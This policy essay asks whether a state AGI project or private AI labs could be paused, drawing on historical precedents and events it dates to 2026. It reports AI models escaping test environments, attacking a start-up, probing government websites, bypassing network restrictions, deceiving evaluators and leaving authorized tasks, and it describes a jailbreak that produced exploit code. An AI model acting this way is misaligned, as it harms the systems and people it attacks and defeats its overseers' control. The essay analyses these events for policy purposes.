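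Nixon announced his decision on November 25, 1969, and Kissinger sent the formal order to the agencies the same day. The United States destroyed its entire stock of biological weapons over the next three years but continued defensive research, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The order was unclear about toxins, the nonliving poisons that organisms make, so Nixon extended the ban to them in February 1970. An order to stop "training" an AI model could be similarly unclear, since staff might reasonably ask whether they could keep adjusting a model they had already built.

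The CIA did not fully comply. Since 1952 it had worked with a division at Fort Detrick that kept poisons and germs for its possible use. In 1970 a CIA branch chief had a supply of shellfish toxin moved from Fort Detrick to a CIA storeroom. When his superior later told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the instruction but left out the toxin, which he already had. CIA director William Colby described this in 1975 to the Church Committee, the Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, which published his testimony in *Intelligence Activities* (1976). The branch chief said the toxin had been so expensive and difficult to isolate that it made no sense to destroy it, particularly when there would be no way to get more.

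The CIA found about 11 grams of the toxin in May 1975, enough for thousands of lethal doses. Two middle-ranking officers acknowledged that they had told nobody above them about it. Secrecy made this easy, because the agency had never cleared more than two or three officers at a time for the Fort Detrick work and had kept few records of it. The agency found the toxin only because Colby repeatedly told staff to report anything questionable from the past, and someone outside the project mentioned the work at Fort Detrick.

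Witnesses disagreed about what the order had been. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, recalled that the agency had given clear instructions to destroy the stockpile. But Nathan Gordon, then chief of the agency's chemistry branch, told the Church Committee that nobody had ordered him to search out and destroy such agents. Both accounts could be true if the instruction was to have the Army destroy what it was holding for the CIA, not to search the CIA's own shelves.

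Overall, the government did obey Nixon. Military records indicate that in 1970 staff at Fort Detrick destroyed the other agents they had been keeping for the CIA. The exception was small, but the motive behind it would be common in an AGI project. A trained model costs far more to make than shellfish toxin did, and an engineer who thought it senseless to delete one might copy its weights onto a few drives and put them in a drawer. This would be a serious problem for an order to destroy a model but would matter less for a pause, because training a more capable model takes a data center, which is much harder to hide from one's superiors.

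Nixon was not closing a failed project, as Congress arguably did with the collider, but the usual objection to this precedent is that he gave up very little. Officials explained at the time that biological weapons were unpredictable, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The review in Issues in Science and Technology, however, says the program had just reached fruition and that Nixon ended it at the height of its success.

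The objection is still mostly right, because a weapon can work without being useful. American commanders already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and those had more predictable effects than a disease would. The Joint Chiefs lost an option they were unlikely to use. If an AGI project gave the armed forces models they relied on every day, an order to stop developing better ones would take away much more, and nothing they already had could replace it. Nixon's decision is good evidence that a president can end a technically successful program over the military's objections, but weak evidence that a president could end one the military depended on.

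### The pause on virus experiments

The closest American precedent for a pause, rather than a permanent ban, concerned "gain-of-function" research on viruses, which gives them new or stronger abilities. Some scientists use this research to learn which mutations might let a virus start a pandemic, but critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one.

In 2014 government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu. On October 17 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It planned to keep the pause in place until it adopted a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. It expected this to take less than a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy (U.S. Government, 2014).

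NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that the pause might affect. Whether a project had to stop depended on how the government funded it. That November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped work funded by contracts, while work funded by grants was only "subject to a voluntary pause". Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the agency would give the affected experiments no new or continuation funding and would handle existing awards case by case. A scientist with a grant could therefore continue until the grant money ran out.

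Researchers objected within a week. KBIA (2014) described a meeting of the government's biosecurity advisers at which a scientist who worked on MERS called it "potentially the worst time" for such a pause, because new cases were appearing. A flu researcher said NIH had told her to stop projects that included monitoring flu viruses already in circulation. The government said in November that it had not meant to interfere with that kind of monitoring. An official at the meeting pointed out that agencies could grant waivers.

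By the time the pause on funding high-risk virus research ended, it had covered 21 projects, and NIH had funded 10 of them through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The rules allowed an exemption if the head of the funding agency determined in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. So the agency that had chosen to support a project also decided whether it was too important to stop. The exempt experiments may all have been worthwhile, but a pause that exempts nearly half the projects it covers is weak. A state AGI project would find it even easier to claim that its work was urgent for national security.

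The pause lasted three years and two months instead of the planned nine months or so because the government took that long to adopt a policy. The advisers had not asked for a longer pause. When a pause can't end until officials finish a document, it can continue by accident. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records that NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, the same day the Department of Health and Human Services issued the policy. Congress did not have to vote. Francis Collins, NIH's director, said the new review process was not a particularly significant change, because NIH had been assessing and funding some of these experiments all along.

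The pause also did not break up the research teams. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes two projects that NIH approved in 2013 and that later fell under the pause. NIH let the scientists redirect the money within their awards to other research, which made the pause easier for them to accept and the paused work easy to resume. Both projects later came back for review under the new policy.

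The rules never bound scientists who worked without federal money, though the government encouraged them to comply voluntarily. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued in 2017 that the moratorium should extend to privately funded experiments, but the new policy governed only federal funding decisions.

Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, May 2025) directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the White House had written a stricter policy. The suspension had to follow the terms of each award, so the president's power again depended on what officials had written into those terms. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

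The new suspension was a more direct test of obedience than the 2014 pause. NIH leaders asked staff at the agency's infectious disease institute to list every project that might count as dangerous, and the staff removed the projects they judged not to qualify before submitting the list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called the removals inappropriate and said that its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the full list submitted for a temporary pause. According to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and Memoli identified another 172 for possible suspension.

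NIH's statement makes this look like resistance by staff, but it may have been experts applying a vague definition to work they understood and their superiors didn't. Either way, the people who knew which projects were dangerous worked for the institute that funded them, and leaders who didn't trust their judgment stopped a great deal of research that may have been harmless. A president who suspected an AGI project's staff of hiding dangerous work would face the same choice between trusting them and stopping far more work than necessary.

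The stricter policy was due in September 2025 but was released on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such work by every American organization would require Congress to act. Institutions that take federal money must now report their privately funded work of this kind. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and may lose eligibility for future grants and contracts if they don't.

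The threat of losing federal funding can influence a university that depends on federal grants. It would have much less effect on a company like Google or Meta, which spends far more on AI than the government pays it.

### Work outside the program

Nixon did not have to worry about private companies, since none had a business in biological weapons. The virus pause did not apply to private work, but the government funded much of the research that worried critics. In AI, private companies already do nearly all frontier work. The third premise is therefore the weakest part of the argument for a single decision point.

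If a state laboratory worked alongside private companies, ordering the laboratory to pause would stop only one developer, and the others might hire its researchers and rent its unused computing power. Of the four forms of state program described earlier, only a takeover combined with a ban on private frontier work would let one order pause all the American work.

A president might be able to impose such a ban indirectly. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defense. The government could use it to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

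Such a ban would also be harder to sustain during a pause, because it would rest on the project's use of the chips. Once the project stopped training, the government would have to keep the chips idle, use them only to run existing models, or let the companies have them back. It would also have to explain to a court why an inactive project still needed them for national defense. A law against private frontier training would not depend on what the project was doing, but Congress would have to pass it, and the AI companies would oppose it with all the means described earlier. Separately, the government's existing powers over private companies might let officials stop some of the work without any state project.

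A single decision point covers one country at most, since no American order would stop work in China or elsewhere. The same is true of a law halting private companies, so this limit does not by itself favor either arrangement. Even Nixon's order did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly expanding its biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

### One order can reverse another

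If one person can stop a program, one person can usually restart it. In July 2025, a footnote in a White House budget office memo appeared to freeze NIH's research money. *Confusion at NIH as administration halts, then releases, billions of dollars* (McDuffie and Haslett, 2025) reported that billions of dollars were in limbo for hours before the administration released them. That was probably a drafting mistake, but officials could reverse a deliberate pause just as quickly.

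The virus experiments are a slower example. Obama's administration paused the funding in 2014, Trump's restored it in 2017, and Trump suspended much of the same kind of research in 2025. In 2014 and 2025 the president reversed his own government's earlier policy, so a change of course doesn't require a new president.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each year there is a one in five chance that the president decides to restart a paused AGI project or is replaced by a successor who does. If the president alone can restart it, the pause has about a one in three chance of lasting five years. If an independent board must also consent, and has its own one in five chance of favoring a restart each year, the pause's chance of lasting five years rises to about four in five, assuming the two decide independently. In practice they would not be fully independent, since news of a Chinese breakthrough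 could persuade both at once, so the benefit would be smaller.

Nixon's order has lasted 57 years because he and later governments added to it. He turned the weapons facility at Fort Detrick over to cancer research, which gave its scientists other work. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. In 1990 Congress made it a crime for anyone, including private citizens, to develop or possess biological weapons. A president who wanted the weapons back would now have to leave the treaty, change the law and rebuild the program.

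An AGI pause could gain the same kind of protection if the president used the first months to get a law through Congress, negotiate a treaty, or move the project's staff and computers to other work. Each step would make the pause harder to reverse and would need the agreement of people who had no part in the original order.

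## How private AI development can be stopped today

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from every customer within hours, without a vote in Congress or a court hearing. This nearly disproved an assumption behind the argument for a single decision point, which is that a private industry has none. Stopping the training of new models would be harder, both for officials and for companies that tried to agree on it among themselves.

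### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

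Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

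David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each customer's nationality as requests came in, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

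Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It said the technique was narrow and had turned up minor, already known flaws. It also argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and open process for doing so.

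The company later tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the recall removed little danger, because anyone who wanted that code could get it elsewhere. The administration took the jailbreak far more seriously. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The published evidence favors Anthropic on this technique, but the model had been public for only three days, and officials could not know whether someone would soon find a more dangerous technique.

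Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted it was unclear why the government had singled out the company, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's representatives spent much of June in Washington. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day, nineteen days after the order.

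In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell officials when it found people misusing its models, to search for security weaknesses and repair them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, lend them staff for testing and set aside computing power for government research. None of these commitments limits what Anthropic may train.

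Both sides had reasons to settle. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company had filed to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could have interfered with the share sale. For the government, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Several news outlets thought officials gave way because foreign rivals might gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable, though The Next Web cautions that this is analysis, not an official explanation. If they are right, the fear of falling behind, which would make a state AGI project hard to pause, also shortened the recall of a private product.

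### What the recall left alone

A president could hardly have stopped a state project faster. Only the Commerce Department had to act. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic could obey quickly because customers reached the models through servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers controlled.

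The order applied to only one company, though, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on competing models with comparable abilities. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI may have been more willing to agree because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

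There are few frontier developers, so the Commerce Department could send each of them a letter on the same day. The number of companies is therefore a smaller obstacle to stopping a private industry than the argument for a single program suggests. The legal limits on what such a letter can require are the more serious obstacle.

The June letter did not cover training, so Anthropic was free to train a successor to Fable throughout the recall, although its foreign employees could not use two powerful tools for two weeks. Its customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor. The recall was also too short to test whether a company would keep obeying for a year while losing customers and investors.

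No court decided whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Officials can therefore threaten to use the same power again, and a company that refused couldn't be sure of winning in court.

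### Export controls

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The company has no chance to comment first, and the department doesn't have to publish the letter. Congress authorized this general kind of export control in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

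The legal difficulty is that using a model may not be an export. When a customer in Paris types a question, the answer goes to Paris, but the model's weights stay on a server in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The June letter covered foreigners from every country, though it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in only a few, such as Russia and China.

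The government would probably reply that access can amount to a transfer. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

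Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, and thinks some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. But he doubts this could justify cutting off all foreign access unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly covered remote use.

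Training a model is even harder to describe as an export than providing access to one. A company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there has sent nothing abroad. The best legal tool might be the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's weights fit the definition of technology better than its answers do. If the Commerce Department required a license for weights, a laboratory might have to keep employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents away from the models they are building.

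That would slow any laboratory that depends on foreign researchers, but the rest of the staff could continue. It might also remove some of the people best able to make the models safe, as Rozenshtein warns. The department can more easily limit training in other countries by refusing licenses for the chips.

### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act is mainly a law for getting things made. To stop AI training under it, a president would have to use its power to allocate scarce materials and services to send chips, electricity or computing time elsewhere.

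The United States has closed an industry in roughly this way before. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to shut, mainly to free their miners and equipment for producing copper and other metals needed for the war. The Board acted under wartime laws that were forerunners of the Defense Production Act. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the mine owners no compensation.

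The wartime closure of the gold mines is an encouraging precedent for a pause, but the government closed them to increase production elsewhere, while a pause in AI might just leave chips idle. A president would have to argue that stopping a dangerous technology is itself a form of national defense. That is a reasonable argument about a dangerous AI model, but it would be a new use of a law meant to increase supply. The current Supreme Court might also defer less to the government than the Court did in 1958, when it was judging an order from a world war.

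Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department has used this power to stop certain cloud services for Russia, so in that respect it suits a recall better than export law does. However, the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials", such as books and films, and a court might treat a model's answers the same way.

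The president can use the act against AI training only if the training has some foreign connection. If an American company trains a model on its own machines with American money, there is little the president can block. Most large AI companies have foreign investors, customers or suppliers, and a determined administration might argue that this is enough. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. A president who stretched the 1977 act to shut American data centers would face a similar objection.

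### The June executive order and new legislation

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the executive order that set up the voluntary 30-day process for early access to new models. The process covers models with advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

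The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise companies that staying out could put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

The Commerce Department then used an older law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic. This did not strictly contradict the June executive order, which says only that the order itself creates no licensing power. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority to forbid a training run. A president could replace the order in a day but would still need a statute to make licensing compulsory.

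Congress could pass a law requiring a license for any training run above a certain size, or giving an agency the power to halt such a run. Regulators would not have to treat the work as an export or a shortage, and the law could cover every company at once, including those with no government contracts or foreign sales.

Some legislators have started in this direction. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). An OpenAI model had just escaped from a test environment and hacked a start-up. In June, House members had written to ask the Commerce Department which laws it thought gave it authority over Anthropic's models, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

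Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed principles for a law that would go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general effort to pace development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The speed limit is the proposal most likely to affect training directly, since it would restrict how fast a company could use its models to build their successors.

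| Power | What it covers | Reach over training in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Technology that goes to foreigners or foreign countries | Indirect, mainly by keeping foreign staff away from weights |
| Defense Production Act | Priority and distribution of goods and services for national defense | Possible through chips, electricity and computing time, but untested |
| Emergency economic powers | Transactions with a foreign interest | Weak, and dependent on foreign investors, customers or suppliers |
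| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary access before release | None |
| A new law | Whatever Congress decides, within the Constitution | Direct |

An administration willing to risk defeat in court could probably combine the existing powers to disrupt training for weeks or months. It could restrict foreign staff, claim computing power for defense work and threaten to recall whatever the companies released next. A company might give in rather than fight. But a pause of a year or more would give the companies time to sue and would need firmer authority than any of these laws clearly provides. In September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a new law might need enough votes to override a veto.

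### The cost of pausing alone

A company can stop its own training without a new law, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. It first paused in July, after its model had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. It paused again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

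The September halt followed another escape. On September 20, an agent in a training environment got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. The company stopped training its newest models, testing them, and running them with outside tools, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued. It decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one.

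Among recent events, this is the closest to a pause as defined here, because training stopped and the halt had a condition for ending. But OpenAI itself set the condition and could decide whether it had been met. No outsider could have required the company to wait longer.

OpenAI's leaders later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Suppose a company pays $30 billion a year for computing power and uses half of it for training. A three-month pause in training would free $3.75 billion worth of computing power, some of which could go to safety research or to serving customers. The greater danger to the company is that its competitors would gain three months, and that customers and researchers would leave for a laboratory with a better model. Those competitors might also have trained an equally dangerous model by then, in which case the pause would have made nobody much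 safer.

That reasoning is weaker for short pauses. OpenAI paused in September and still released a new leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the pause evidently didn't ruin the company. Stopping early may also save a company money, since another escape could bring lawsuits or a government order. The competitive argument is stronger against a pause that lasts a year or has no clear end.

A company can also hold back a model it has already trained. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product,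 which is better evidence of self-restraint than a written promise. But OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 within weeks, so it withheld one model but kept competing.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work after finding that its models had escaped from test environments during outside evaluations. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze some of its training environments and suspended training it considered nonessential.

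In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety's organizers cited this decision in November when they published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Competition may explain the decision, but a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and a company that can withdraw its promise at that point has committed to very little. Promises by single companies are therefore a poor substitute for a rule that applies to all of them.

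In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problems can be solved, while others want training to stop. Another idea under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

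If a company kept a model internal, officials would have nothing to recall, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases, and Anthropic said it might also slow down or hold back. The decision would still be up to these companies, whose own employees are worried, though employees who are hard to replace can at least threaten to resign.

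### Why an agreement between companies is risky

If all the leading companies paused together, none would lose ground to the others, but American antitrust law makes a joint pause difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to produce less as one of the clearest violations. An agreement among AI companies to train fewer models looks a lot like such a deal. Customers who sue and win can collect three times what they lost.

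A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have to explain why their case was different. A shared safety test would be easier to defend, because courts generally weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition.

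On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

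The subscribers object to competitors agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. As further evidence of an agreement, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the employees were asking for government support for a global effort, which makes their statement look more like lobbying than a private deal.

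No court appears to have ruled on the subscribers' argument, but the case is less than three months old. They may have trouble winning, since an essay and three approving replies don't obviously commit anyone to a date or a limit. A more specific agreement would be easier to challenge. One that named the models each company would delay, and for how long, would be the most useful for safety but would also carry the most legal risk for the companies.

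Amodei anticipated this problem and suggested in his essay that the government either mediate talks between the laboratories or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. The two may have had different activities in mind. As Altman's view implies, companies can probably share incident reports and safety tests without much antitrust risk. Amodei's caution makes more sense if they discuss when each will train its next model.

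A waiver from officials might also leave the companies open to private lawsuits. The Justice Department can announce that it doesn't plan to sue over an arrangement, but the announcement doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Congress could protect the companies from those suits. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

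The Defense Production Act might let AI companies agree to pause training without violating antitrust law. One provision allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense, and companies that follow the terms have a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Pausing AI training would be a much stranger use, since the provision was written for shortages and emergencies. An agreement might still be easier to defend in court than an order under the same law, because the companies would have consented and would not be the ones suing. But the administration would have to support it, and Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

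### The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discuss

On November 30 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models could pass each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

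Altman and Brockman's proposal would set a series of limits on AI capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies were keeping to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They did suggest a measure of how well a model predicts text, called perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Engineers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 in this example. A lower loss means better predictions. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

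OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure the week before and published OpenAI's own scores. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, which evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A limit on perplexity would catch at least some of this progress, which a limit on chips would miss.

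Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The most basic problem with a limit based on loss is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practices tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

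Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. A company that had reached the limit in pretraining would also have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage, because a model can learn to earn rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

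Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This seems better than relying on loss alone, since a company would find it harder to cheat on several measures at once. But the extra measures require more judgment, and competitors could argue for months about whether a model had sped up research by a given amount.

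According to Kaplan, laboratories could adopt the OpenAI plan individually, each promising to respect the same limits. That might reduce the antitrust risk, because the law forbids agreements but not similar decisions that companies reach separately. In their lawsuit, though, the subscribers treat a set of public replies to an essay as an agreement, so a judge might have to decide how separate the companies' promises were. Companies could also withdraw separate promises more easily, as Anthropic did in February.

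## Whether the officials in charge would choose to stop

The power to order a pause is useful only if the person who holds it is willing to use it. A company's chief executive has to weigh a pause against what competitors would do with the time. A president who ran a state AGI project would not have to worry about American competitors, only about China, but might have founded the project to beat China.

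### A longer lead and less freedom to use it

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this trade-off in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They compare several competing projects with a single one, which the government would create by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that how long the United States can pause depends on its lead over China. A six-month pause would put it behind if its lead were two months, but not if its lead were a year. They think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival. Merging the American companies' projects would combine their computing power, so the United States could move faster now, lengthen its lead, and have more time to pause later.

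A merger would also allow more of the existing lead to be used for a pause. Suppose the best American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one but only one month ahead of its closest American competitor. If that company paused alone, it could stop for only a month before losing first place, whereas a government in charge of all the American work could pause for nine months before the Chinese company caught up.

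Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but they doubt the gain is as large as it looks. Regulation could also slow a race between companies. Companies sometimes examine one another's systems and publish safety research to seem safer than their competitors, and a single project would have less reason to do so.

The American lead over China might not grow, either. China could merge its own projects in response. A single national project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try harder to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the chips are made.

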